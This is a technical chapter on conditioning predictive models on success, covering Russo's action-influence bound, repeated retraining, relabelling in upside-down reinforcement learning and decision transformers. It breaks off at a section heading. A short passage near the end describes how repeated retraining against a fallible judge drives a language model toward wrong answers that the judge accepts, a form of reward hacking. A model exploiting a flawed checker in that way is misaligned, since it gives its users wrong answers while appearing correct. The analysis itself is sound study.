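Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results can reduce both incoherence and delusion without an expert. They test this with a padlock game and tic-tac-toe. In the trader's case, the new records would show losses on half the purchases, because the model made those purchases without information on which way the stock would move.

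## How much one round of conditioning on success improves behaviour

In the card game, the conditioned policy predicts its own later choices incorrectly, but it still wins more often than the random players it learned from. Russo proves that exact conditioning on the outcome that matters never lowers the success rate. The gain depends on how much the choice of action affected success in the data.

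Russo calls that quantity *action-influence*. At each state, it is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average (the squared coefficient of variation), with each action weighted by how often the behaviour policy takes it. It is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if every action it takes is equally likely to succeed.

### The gain from a single choice

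Let p(a) be the behaviour policy's probability of an action, Q(a) the chance of success after it, and V the overall chance of success, which is the average of Q(a) weighted by p(a). Conditioning on success multiplies each p(a) by Q(a)/V. The new success rate is therefore

sum over actions of p(a) × Q(a)/V × Q(a) = E[Q²] ÷ V

Subtracting the old rate V and dividing by V gives the relative improvement:

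(E[Q²] − V²) ÷ V² = variance of Q ÷ V² = action-influence

Russo measures the size of the policy change by the *chi-squared divergence*. This takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages these squares using the old probabilities. Conditioning makes the ratio Q(a)/V, so the divergence is the average of (Q/V − 1)², which again equals the variance of Q divided by V².

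For the courier at the shop, the average of Q² is 0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.208, and V² is 0.1936. The difference is 0.0144, so the action-influence is 0.0144 ÷ 0.1936, or about 0.074. The success rate should therefore rise by about 7.4 percent of its old value, from 44 to about 47.3 percent, which matches the result of counting trips.

A variance can't be negative, so changing a single choice in this way can't lower the success rate. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) had already linked improvement to this variance for an algorithm that imitates actions in proportion to the return that followed them.

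### Longer episodes

In a longer episode, Q(a) assumes that the behaviour policy makes the later choices. The guarantee still holds when the conditioned policy makes them instead, which we can show by switching policies one step at a time. Switching only the first choice raises the success rate, in relative terms, by the action-influence at the starting state. Switching the second choice cannot lower the chance of success from any state the first choice leads to, and the same is true at every later step. The relative improvement over the whole episode is therefore at least the action-influence at the starting state.

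One round of conditioning on success can improve behaviour by much more than the action-influence of the first action alone would. The opening card has an action-influence of 1/9, which alone would raise the random players' success rate from 37.5 to 41.7 percent. The conditioned policy reaches 66.7 percent because it also plays better after opening with a diamond. Incoherence makes it open with a diamond too rarely, which limits the gain but doesn't reverse it.

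The guarantee fails if the state omits something that influenced the recorded agents, such as the expert trader's private information. It also applies only to a policy that samples its actions, not to one that always takes the most probable action.

The improvement from one round of conditioning is measured against the average of the pooled data, which may be worse than some of the policies that produced the data. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem for models that pursue several goals. Suppose one action reaches goal A 70 percent of the time and goal B otherwise, while another action does the opposite. A model that always chooses the better action for its goal succeeds 70 percent of the time. If an engineer pools equal numbers of its records for each goal, each action makes up half the data. Conditioning on a goal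 then selects the better action 70 percent of the time, so it succeeds 58 percent of the time. That is better than the pooled data's 50 percent but worse than the original model's 70 percent. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which the loss is about 13 percent, and they prove that repeating the process can make a policy steadily worse.

### A limit on change that the data set

Russo also shows that success conditioning solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods estimate from old data how much a new policy would improve on the old one, and they limit how far the policy can move so that the estimate stays accurate. Success conditioning gives the largest estimated improvement among policies that satisfy

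average chi-squared change ≤ average action-influence

where both averages weight each state by how often successful trajectories visit it.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a fixed amount of squared change, the estimated improvement is largest when the relative change in each action's probability is proportional to its advantage. Bayes' rule satisfies this condition because it gives a relative change of Q/V − 1, which is the action's advantage divided by V.

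Russo calls the method conservative because a chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much the probability of rare actions can rise. If the behaviour policy takes an action one time in a million and the chi-squared divergence is limited to 1, the new policy can take that action at most about 0.1 percent of the time. With the same limit on the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, it could take the action up to about 9.5 percent of the time.

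However, this comparison uses a limit fixed in advance, whereas the limit for success conditioning equals the distance that conditioning moves the policy. That distance can be very large if a rare action works much better than the common ones.

### A tiny gain and a large one

Russo's example of a tiny gain has two slot machines, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. The behaviour policy plays each half the time and succeeds on 50 percent of plays. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505, so the success rate becomes

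0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

The action-influence is only 0.0001. With enough data, an optimizer would find the better machine and always play it, but one round of conditioning closes just 1 percent of the gap between the original policy and that optimum.

A game from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows the opposite case. The behaviour policy takes a good action with probability ε and a poor one otherwise. The good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε and the poor one with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 plays contain about 100 good actions, of which about 99 succeed, and 9,900 poor actions, of which about 99 also succeed. Each action accounts for half the successes, so the conditioned policy takes each half the time. Its success rate rises from about 2 percent to 50 percent, although always taking the good action would succeed 99 percent of the time.

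| Choice | Action-influence | Success in the data | After one round | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar machines | 0.0001 | 50% | 50.005% | 50.5% |
| Courier at the shop | 0.074 | 44% | 47.3% | 80% |
| Rare good action | 24.25 | 1.98% | 50% | 99% |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues present the last game as a failure because the conditioned policy still performs far worse than the best policy. The same result is a 25-fold improvement by the measure used in Russo's theorem. Both descriptions are accurate, but an engineer who needs a reliable agent will care more about the remaining gap.

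Engineers can also use the equality to spot a tiny gain without running any new episodes. They can compare the two models' action probabilities at the states in held-out successful trajectories. If the probabilities hardly differ, the first-order effect of conditioning is small. The test requires each model's full distribution over actions, because looking only at the actions in the successful records would bias the estimate. Russo leaves open how well the test works in large-scale training.

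### Turning returns into successes

The guarantee covers only the event in the condition, so it is consistent with the gambling game, where asking for a return of 5 made the average return fall. The engineer wants a high average return, and a return of 5 is a poor proxy for that.

Russo converts returns into yes-or-no outcomes by rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1, then labelling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A trajectory with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being labelled a success, and it keeps whichever label it gets. Under any policy, the chance of success then equals the average rescaled return, so conditioning on these labels cannot lower the average return. Eysenbach and colleagues had used a similar construction to connect conditioning with older reinforcement learning algorithms.

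Returns in the gambling game run from −15 to 5, so the average rescaled returns are 0.5 for the large gamble, 0.625 for the small gamble and 0.8 for the safe action. After conditioning on the faithful labels, the model chooses these actions with probabilities of about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. This improves the average return safely but modestly, from −2.17 to −1.69.

The gain also depends on the scale. If the engineer allowed for losses of up to 95, even though no action lost more than 15, the rescaled averages would be 0.9, 0.925 and 0.96. These are so close together that one round would raise the average return by only about 0.07, instead of 0.47.

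### Why a threshold can help and then hurt

A cruder criterion, such as "the return is above a threshold", can separate good actions from bad ones more sharply. Russo's formula compares the gain in average return from changing one choice with a proxy and with faithful labels:

proxy's gain ÷ faithful gain = √(proxy's action-influence ÷ faithful action-influence) × alignment

*Alignment* is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between how good each action is by the proxy and how good it is by the true objective. Higher influence makes the policy change more, which helps if alignment is positive and does harm if it is negative.

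The table applies the formula to the gambling game, where the average return in the data is −2.17.

| Condition | Action-influence | Alignment | Average return after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 0.037 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Return of at least 1 | 0.125 | 0.91 | −1.38 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 0.67 | 0.995 | −0.17 |
| Return of exactly 5 | 2.0 | −0.81 | −5.00 |

Requesting exactly 1 works better than using faithful labels because it strongly favors the safe action and agrees almost perfectly with the actions' true ranking. Requesting 5 has three times the influence, but it favors the action with the worst average. The formula gives about 7.4 × (−0.81), or −6, so this proxy loses six times as much as the faithful label gains.

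Russo shows the same pattern with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine are volatile, with an average payout of 0.5 but many payouts close to 0 or 1. The other pays 0.9 on average, and most of its payouts are near that value. The behaviour policy plays all 100 equally often. Moderately high thresholds improve the average payout more than faithful labels do, but extreme thresholds lower it by favouring the volatile machines.

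In a simplified version, all the volatile machines have the same payout distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range, and the good machine accounts for 1 percent of the recorded plays. Conditioning on faithful labels raises its share to 1.8 percent, and counting only payouts above 0.8 as successes raises it to 3 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, its share falls to about 0.2 percent, because the good machine rarely pays that much. Even with the 0.8 threshold, the policy plays the volatile machines 97 percent of the time.

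### Text and uncertain environments

Text generation avoids one further problem because its environment is deterministic. Karwowski and Douglas also prove that in such an environment, the conditioned policy reproduces the successful trajectories in their original proportions. If a program judges only the finished text, an exactly conditioned language model would therefore answer correctly every time after one round, provided that the original model had a nonzero probability of doing so. The gains in the earlier table are smaller because chance still affects the results of those games after the agent has acted.

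In a deterministic environment, the model is also trained on the states it will encounter. Successful records from a stochastic environment contain too many states that followed good luck and too few that followed bad luck. Suppose traffic jams affect half of all trips but only 1 in 20 successful ones. A network trained on the successful trips has few examples of what to do in a jam, even though it will often encounter one.

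Russo gives a bound on what this costs:

gap in success rate ≤ √(MΔ/2)

Here the gap is between the trained network and the exact conditioned policy. Δ is how much more prediction loss the network has than the exact policy over a whole successful trajectory. M is the largest ratio of how often the conditioned policy visits a state to how often successful records do. This ratio is inverted in Russo's main text but correct in the proof. M is 1 for plain text and at least 10 in the traffic example, where it makes the bound about three times as large.

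Even when M is 1, the bound guarantees a small gap only if the fit is very good. An extra loss of 0.02, which averages 0.00002 per token over a 1,000-token answer, still allows a gap of 10 percentage points.

A language model that uses tools no longer has this protection, because a website or a customer can respond differently to the same action. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate successful runs by Kimi K3. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with network access, using three different agent programs, and 40,820 successful runs were kept for training. Russo's guarantee compares the conditioned policy with the one that produced the data, which here would be Kimi K3, so it does not directly predict how much Qwen3.5-9B improves.

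### Weighting by the exponential of reward

Success conditioning keeps successful trajectories and drops the rest. A related approach keeps them all but weights each one by the exponential of its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this gives the solution to a common objective for fine-tuning language models:

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

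The penalty keeps the new model close to the original, and β sets its strength. The distribution that maximizes the objective is

P(text) = original P(text) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from this distribution. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are identical.

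If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, correct answers get a weight of exp(1/β) and wrong answers get 1. A model that was correct 44 percent of the time would then be correct 68 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 0.2. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β approaches zero, the reweighted distribution approaches the original model conditioned on a correct answer. In that limit, wrong answers disappear and correct ones keep their relative probabilities.

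This limit differs from having no penalty. With β set to zero, the objective gives the same score to a model that spreads its probability over many correct answers and one that always repeats a single correct answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing a graded reward without a penalty would put all the probability on the highest-scoring text. They argue that fine-tuning with a penalty works because it approximates a useful distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

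Developers don't always use the explicit penalty that this result assumes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence often has a similar effect, but expresses doubt that the formal result covers such implicit limits.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to stochastic environments. If an engineer weights the courier's recorded trips by the exponential of their outcomes with β = 0.1, the footpath gets about 18 percent, almost the same as with success conditioning. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead weights each route by the exponential of its average success rate, which gives the footpath 86 percent. Weighting individual outcomes again gives credit for luck, which is the problem Levine uses variational inference to correct. Štrupl and colleagues avoid exponential weights in their proof because such transformations can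 change which policy is best.

### Finite data and imperfect fitting

Apart from the bound on prediction loss, Russo's results describe an exact conditional distribution and do not cover errors from limited data or an imperfect network. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes an experiment in which those errors cancelled most of the gain. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, learned to solve counting problems with whole-number answers. It made 192 attempts at each of 100 training problems, then trained on the attempts that a program had checked and found correct.

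On new problems, the original model was correct in 42.5 percent of sampled attempts. It solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so exact conditioning would have made it correct almost every time. One round of training on its successes raised its accuracy to between 51 and 54 percent, depending on the set of training problems. Even this gain may come from better formatting, since a control run that rewarded the model for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60 percent.

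When the model always chose its most probable next token, accuracy barely changed, starting at 67.3 percent and ending between 65.9 and 69.6 percent. Russo's guarantee doesn't cover this way of choosing tokens, even with exact conditioning.

The model had to apply what it learned from 100 problems to new ones, and most of the successful attempts came from easy problems. In the mixed-difficulty set, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 attempts the model trained on.

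Chaudhry compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at a problem and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. GRPO reached 74.3 to 78.8 percent when the model chose its most probable tokens. It learned from failures as well as successes, and it sampled new attempts from the updated model at each of 300 training steps. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly notes that training without negative examples keeps a model close to the policy that produced its data, which limits its progress until it samples again.

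Kruszewski and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. Training on successful samples penalizes a model heavily for missing any kind of correct answer, so a model that can't fit them all may also assign some probability to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning penalizes wrong answers more heavily but may neglect some correct ones. The two methods can therefore produce different models even when the target is the same conditional distribution. Chaudhry's experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and it covers only one model and one kind of problem.

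## What happens when the model is retrained on its own successes

A developer can let a conditioned policy act, record how each episode turns out, retrain the model on the results, and condition it again. The developer can *filter* the episodes, keeping only those that achieved the requested outcome, or *relabel* them, keeping every episode as a correct example of whatever outcome it reached, as upside-down reinforcement learning does. Both methods can lead to the best policy in a deterministic environment, but relabelling can prevent the model from ever reaching it in a stochastic one.

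### The card game, round by round

After one round of conditioning, the card player opens with a diamond a third of the time and wins all of those games. It wins half the games it opens with a heart. In 600 new games, it therefore wins all 200 diamond games and 200 of the 400 heart games. Filtering keeps these 400 wins, half of which began with a diamond, so the retrained player opens with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart.

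| Rounds of conditioning | Opens with a diamond | Wins | Incoherence at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 256/257 | 513/514 | 0.38 |

In the first round, the diamond's estimated value depended on what random players did next. From the second round on, the records show what the conditioned policy does next, so the diamond is valued correctly. Recovery takes longer when the winning plan is longer. In the version that requires ten diamonds in a row, the odds take eight rounds after the first to become even.

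The last column uses Karwowski and Douglas's refined measure, which compares the player with a reference policy that opens with a diamond two thirds of the time. The player matches that rate in round three and then exceeds it, so measured incoherence rises while play keeps improving. In their proof that incoherence vanishes under retraining, Karwowski and Douglas therefore lower the temperature towards zero as the number of rounds grows. In their 140 small decision problems, low incoherence at temperature 1 still tracked return closely over the first four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.98 within each problem.

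### Why repetition reaches the best policy

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly conditioning a policy on success converges to an optimal policy. Their theorem covers deterministic and stochastic environments with finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a yes-or-no reward that depends only on the final state and action. It assumes that the policy observes the whole state and that the original policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state. Each round must also condition exactly, and always on the same success event.

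For a single choice, the policy after k rounds is

P(action after k rounds) ∝ P(action in the data) × P(success | action)^k

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The courier at the shop starts with odds of 1 to 9 for the footpath, and each round doubles them. The footpath's share rises from 10 percent to 18, 31, 47 and then 64 percent, and it passes 99 percent in the tenth round. Progress is much slower when the actions are nearly equal. With Russo's two slot machines, which succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, the better machine needs about 230 rounds to reach 99 percent of plays.

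For longer episodes, the proof works backwards from the last choice, which converges by the formula above because no later choices affect its success rate. As the later choices approach the best ones, the success rate of each earlier action approaches the highest rate that action allows, so by the same formula the model comes to favor the best earlier action. Dynamic programming also works backwards through an episode, but retraining doesn't require anyone to calculate the value of an action.

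According to the proof, equally good actions also keep their original proportions. This is true for a single choice but can fail in longer episodes. Suppose a heart opening always wins, while random players who open with a diamond win a quarter of their games. The first round of retraining would make heart openings four times as common as diamond openings. Later rounds would keep that ratio, even though both openings would by then win every game.

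The assumption that every action keeps some probability is hard to guarantee with limited data. In 1,000 random games of the ten-diamond version, there is a 38 percent chance that nobody plays ten diamonds. Filtering would then remove the diamond opening permanently. Russo's result implies that no exact round lowers the success rate, but he leaves open whether repeated rounds converge. Nothing forces the policy to keep exploring, so retraining could get stuck on a poor policy.

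### Two other routes to the same policies

Karwowski and Douglas show that two other procedures can produce the same sequence of policies as repeated retraining. One is lowering the temperature, which means that an engineer raises every chance of success to the power k and then conditions the original policy once, instead of retraining it k times. In the card game with k = 2, a heart sequence's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while three diamonds still win for certain. There are four heart sequences and one winning diamond sequence, so the odds between hearts and diamonds are even, as they are after two rounds of retraining.

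The other procedure adds the logarithm of each action's probability under the latest conditioned policy to that action's original reward, then conditions random players on the new reward. This penalizes actions that the last round made unlikely. Conditioning multiplies probabilities by the exponential of the reward, so adding a logarithm to the reward has the same effect as changing the policy. If the original players did not choose uniformly, the logarithm has to replace their probabilities, which would otherwise count twice.

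Folding matches retraining in any environment, as long as each round starts from the original reward. A cumulative version, which adds each new logarithm to the previous round's reward, matches retraining only in deterministic environments. In those environments, its first four steps give the policies that retraining reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds.

Lowering the temperature also matches retraining only in deterministic environments. In Karwowski and Douglas's counterexample the difference is small, with one action's probability at 41.0 percent after two rounds of retraining and 41.2 percent at the corresponding temperature. But the difference can be much larger. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a 50 percent chance of success, while another leads to certain success 40 percent of the time and certain failure otherwise. After ten rounds, a retrained policy takes the better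 first action 90 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature by the same amount makes the policy take the worse action 99.8 percent of the time, because raising the chances of success to the tenth power shrinks 1/2 to about 1/1,000 but leaves 1 unchanged. Levine found the same optimism about luck in control as inference.

Text generation is deterministic, so the equivalence there lets developers choose when to use extra computation to get better answers. Karwowski and Douglas compare a lower temperature to generating many answers for each question and keeping the best. Retraining moves that computation into training.

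### Refreshing the data after every step

A training round usually consists of many small adjustments to the network, all based on the same batch of successes. Russo considers the case where the developer collects a new batch after every adjustment. The result is REINFORCE, a standard *policy-gradient* method, which adjusts the network in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

The imitation loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the actions in successful episodes. At the moment when the network is still the policy that produced the data,

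direction that lowers the imitation loss = direction that raises the success rate ÷ success rate

The courier's choice at the shop confirms this. As the footpath's probability rises, the success rate increases at a rate of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the imitation loss falls at a rate of 0.18 ÷ 0.10 − 0.82 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.91, which equals 0.40 ÷ 0.44. The two methods therefore differ only in step size. The imitation step is divided by the success rate, so it is larger when success is rare.

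The methods diverge after the first adjustment. With more training steps on the old batch, the footpath's share levels off at 18 percent. REINFORCE keeps collecting new trips, and the share continues towards 100 percent. Russo points out that reusing a batch can make sense because collecting new episodes often takes far more resources than extra training steps. Training on successes and policy-gradient reinforcement learning can therefore be the same procedure with different schedules for collecting data.

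### A padlock and a board game

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of its secret code never changed, and the other five changed in every game. The recorded experts knew the whole code and opened the lock within 15 moves. A model trained on these records could learn the ten fixed positions but had to guess the rest. After flipping the last switches, the model predicted that the lock would open, because the lock had always opened for the experts.

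The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, marking the ones that failed. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predicted chance of an open lock with the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The model had learned that its guesses often fail, but not what the code was. The expert records still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05 percent of the time.

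This correction required the failed attempts. If the researchers had kept only the successes, every record would again have ended with an open lock, and the model could not have learned to predict any other outcome. Filtering for successes is enough to improve the model's choice of actions, but it can't correct a false prediction of success.

In the incoherence experiment, a small transformer learned tic-tac-toe from all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. Each round of retraining used 10,000 of the model's own games, in which it always moved first. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. Incoherence here is the divergence between the model's play when conditioned on winning and its ordinary play.

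| Conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose, and for the first player it ended higher than it started. Douglas and colleagues had not predicted a steady fall, because their theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit.

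Retraining also changed how the model played when it wasn't conditioned on winning. Its score when moving first, the role it was retrained on, rose from 0.57 to 0.77, higher than its score before retraining when conditioned on winning. Its score when moving second stayed near 0.32.

### How relabelling can undo progress

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. They study a model that pursues several goals and relabels every episode with the goal it reached. Their counterexample has the same form as Eysenbach and colleagues' two-goal problem, in which each of two actions usually reaches its own goal but sometimes the other.

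Suppose each of two goals, A and B, has a matching action that reaches it 60 percent of the time and reaches the other goal the rest of the time. The best policy always picks the matching action, so it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it plays 500 episodes for each goal, 300 of the episodes that end at A used A's action and 200 used B's. Relabelling treats all 500 as good examples of how to reach A, so the retrained model picks the matching action only 60 percent of the time, and its success rate drops to 52 percent. It stays there in every later round, even with unlimited data. A model that starts out choosing at random improves from 50 percent to the same 52 percent and then stops improving.

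The two update rules show why this result is compatible with the convergence theorem:

- Filtering: new P(action | goal) ∝ old P(action | goal) × P(goal reached | action)
- Relabelling: new P(action | goal) ∝ average P(action) over all goals × P(goal reached | action)

With filtering, each round starts from what the model has already learned about this goal, so the odds of the right action grow from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4. Relabelling instead starts each round from an average of the model's actions across all goals. In this example that average is always half and half, so the odds return to 1.5 every time. Douglas and colleagues' theorem concerns a single success event, so there are no other goals to average over.

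Upside-down reinforcement learning averages over even more, because an action the agent took while pursuing one combination of return and horizon becomes an example for another. Štrupl and colleagues prove that convergence to the best policy is impossible whenever, with one step left, two goals require different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal, because no average policy can favor both required actions strongly enough.

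The failure disappears if the model trains only on episodes that achieved their own command. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) points out that the procedure then becomes reward-weighted regression, which Štrupl and colleagues had proved to converge in an earlier paper. But this discards most of the data, and the main attraction of relabelling was learning from every episode.

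### Environments that are almost deterministic

In a deterministic environment, relabelling converges to the best policy. The probability of an action that cannot reach the goal is multiplied by zero, so the action disappears however common it was before. Schmidhuber proposed the repeated procedure only for deterministic environments, but later researchers also used it in slightly random ones, often with good results.

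The 2025 analysis helps explain those results. It proves that after any fixed number of rounds, performance is close to the best possible if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In the two-goal example, relabelling lowers performance by 8 percentage points when the matching action works 60 percent of the time and by about 1 point when it works 99 percent of the time.

The guarantee for endlessly repeated rounds is narrower. It requires either that training episodes can begin from every state and command that matters, that the deterministic environment has only one best policy, or that each round mixes a little random choice into the policy. All these results assume finite environments, unlimited data and perfect fitting. Štrupl and colleagues also found stochastic environments in which a tiny change in the probabilities causes a large jump in performance, so good results in one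 environment with substantial randomness are weak evidence of good results in a similar one.

### Repetition amplifies the request

Filtering on a fixed event makes the policy better at achieving that event, which may not be what the engineer wants. In the gambling game, the best policy always takes the safe action, which earns 1. The table shows the average return after repeated filtering on different events.

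| Event requested | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label drawn in proportion to the return | −1.69 | −0.82 | 0.68 |
| Return of at least 1 | −1.38 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Return of exactly 1 | −0.17 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Return of exactly 5 | −5.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The first three requested returns all favor the safe action, so repeated retraining eventually leads the model to choose it. Requesting a return of 5 leaves only the large gamble after the first round, and later rounds cannot correct that.

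A request can also raise the average return at first and lower it later. Suppose half the recorded plays in a game lose 5. Another 49 percent use a good action that earns 1 on 80 percent of plays and nothing otherwise. The last 1 percent use a reckless action that earns 1 on 90 percent of plays and loses 100 on the rest. Retraining only on plays that earned 1 raises the average return from −2.2 to 0.58 in one round, mainly by removing the plays that lose 5. But the reckless action earns 1 slightly more often than the good one, so its share grows each round. The average return falls to −0.95 by round 20 and approaches −9.1 with further rounds, a decline that a test of only the first round would miss.

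Upside-down reinforcement learning bases its commands on the best episodes in its memory, which creates another danger. In the gambling game, the memory would soon contain only lucky large gambles, and the program would keep issuing commands for a return of 5. Štrupl and colleagues describe the same risk wherever high returns are rare and failed attempts at them end badly. When the only possible returns are 0 and 1, however, the memory fills with successes and every command is for a return of 1. Relabelling then becomes filtering, and the procedure converges.

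### Online decision transformers

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) applied the loop to decision transformers. The model first trains on a fixed dataset. It then acts with a target return of twice the expert's, adds each new episode to a memory that starts with the best episodes from that dataset, and trains on the relabelled episodes. The training objective keeps the model's actions somewhat random so that it continues to explore.

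After 200,000 steps of practice, the transformer's average score on eight locomotion datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6. Implicit Q-learning rose from 74.0 to 74.7 with the same amount of practice. About three fifths of the transformer's gain came from a single dataset for a hopping robot, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. It did not improve on HalfCheetah. In the small robot maze, its score rose from 53.1 to 88.5.

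Retraining also changed how the model responded to the target return. Before retraining, the hopping robot's return rose with the target over most of the range, but afterwards almost any target produced nearly the same high return. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model, which had begun by imitating many levels of skill, had concentrated on a single policy.

Without relabelling, the model soon stopped improving. But later researchers considered supervised training the bottleneck even with relabelling. This training teaches the network which action goes with a given return, whereas improvement depends on knowing how a different action would change the return. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) therefore adds a reinforcement learning signal to the supervised loss.

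Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, replace the supervised loss with GRPO during practice. GRPO compares an action's probability under the new network with its probability under the network that chose it. Relabelling spoils this comparison because the old network chose the action when asked for a very high return, but the relabelled record pairs it with the lower return that followed. With relabelling, the hopping robot's performance improved briefly and then collapsed, and a robot hand being trained to open a door learned nothing. Without relabelling, Luo and Zhu report better results than earlier online decision transformers. Their network still receives a target return, but its training rewards high returns whether or not they match the target.

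### Language models trained on their own correct answers

Russo's examples of success conditioning in language models include a stage in the training of DeepSeek-R1 and STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Both filter on a single event in a deterministic environment, so the problem of averaging over goals does not arise.

If a program judges correctness without error, exact conditioning makes a second round of retraining unnecessary. Real models need more rounds because they fit the successes imperfectly, as in Chaudhry's counting experiment.

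When the judge is fallible, repeated retraining favors the answers it accepts most reliably. After k exact rounds, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times the kth power of its chance of acceptance. If the judge accepts a few wrong answers more reliably than the correct ones, the model will eventually produce those wrong answers almost exclusively, as happens with the reckless action in the game above.

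### When the result is an optimizer

An optimizer disregards how rare an action was in the data. Under repeated filtering, an action's original rarity counts once, while its advantage in success rate counts again in every round. A better action therefore becomes more common than a weaker one after roughly

log(how many times rarer it was) ÷ log(how many times more often it succeeds)

rounds. The courier's footpath, nine times rarer and twice as reliable, overtakes the road in the fourth round. An action that agents took once in a million times, but that doubles the chance of success, needs 20.

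A retrained predictor can be called an optimizer once differences in success outweigh the original action frequencies wherever those differences are large enough to matter. The number of rounds this takes depends on the problem. The card player qualifies by the tenth round, but a player choosing between Russo's two nearly equal slot machines would need hundreds. The policy optimizes for the event used for filtering, and it can choose only among actions that survived every round. A model that relabels across goals in a stochastic environment may never qualify. In the two-goal example, it still takes the wrong action 40 percent of the time after any number of rounds.

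## Where conditioning produces competent goal pursuit

Some conditioned predictors play dozens of video games at a human level or fold laundry for two hours without a break. Most of them condition on something better than a fixed target return.

### A model that infers its own target

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum et al., 2022) trained one network to play 41 Atari games. The data were 4.1 billion steps of play from agents that each learned a single game, recorded throughout their training, from beginner to expert.

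An engineer would struggle to pick a sensible target for every moment of 41 games, so the network predicts the return-to-go itself. The program then samples a target from these predictions after shifting them towards high returns:

weight of a return = P(return | history) × exp(10 × (return − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest))

The researchers sorted returns into whole numbers from −20 to 100, and every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by about 2.7. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90 percent to a return of 40, 9.9 percent to 64, and 0.1 percent to 88. Reweighting changes these probabilities to about 53, 43 and 3 percent. The program therefore often targets the good return of 64 but seldom the nearly impossible 88.

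It samples a new target at every step, so an early mistake doesn't leave the agent with an unreachable target. For example, the courier with one parcel left would almost never receive a target of 2.

Averaged over the middle half of the results, the decision transformer scored 126 percent of human level, compared with 101 percent for its training data. It beat plain behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Cloning only the best 10 percent of trajectories worked better than cloning all of them, but not as well as the decision transformer trained on all the data. On the robot benchmarks, filtered cloning had matched the decision transformer. Larger versions of the model also scored higher, while conservative Q-learning did not improve with size. Agents trained on a single game were still stronger. Lee and colleagues trained only one copy of the model, so they could not measure how much results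 vary between training runs.

The sampling rule is safe only where luck has little effect on returns. Choosing a return this way and then an action makes each action's probability proportional to its frequency in the data times the average exponential of its return. This is the same optimism that Levine found in control as inference. In the earlier gambling game, with the formula scaled to returns between −15 and 5, the rule would take the large gamble 71 percent of the time and lose about 3.6 per play. Atari games are close enough to deterministic that a high return mostly reflects good play.

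### Guidance strength as a dial

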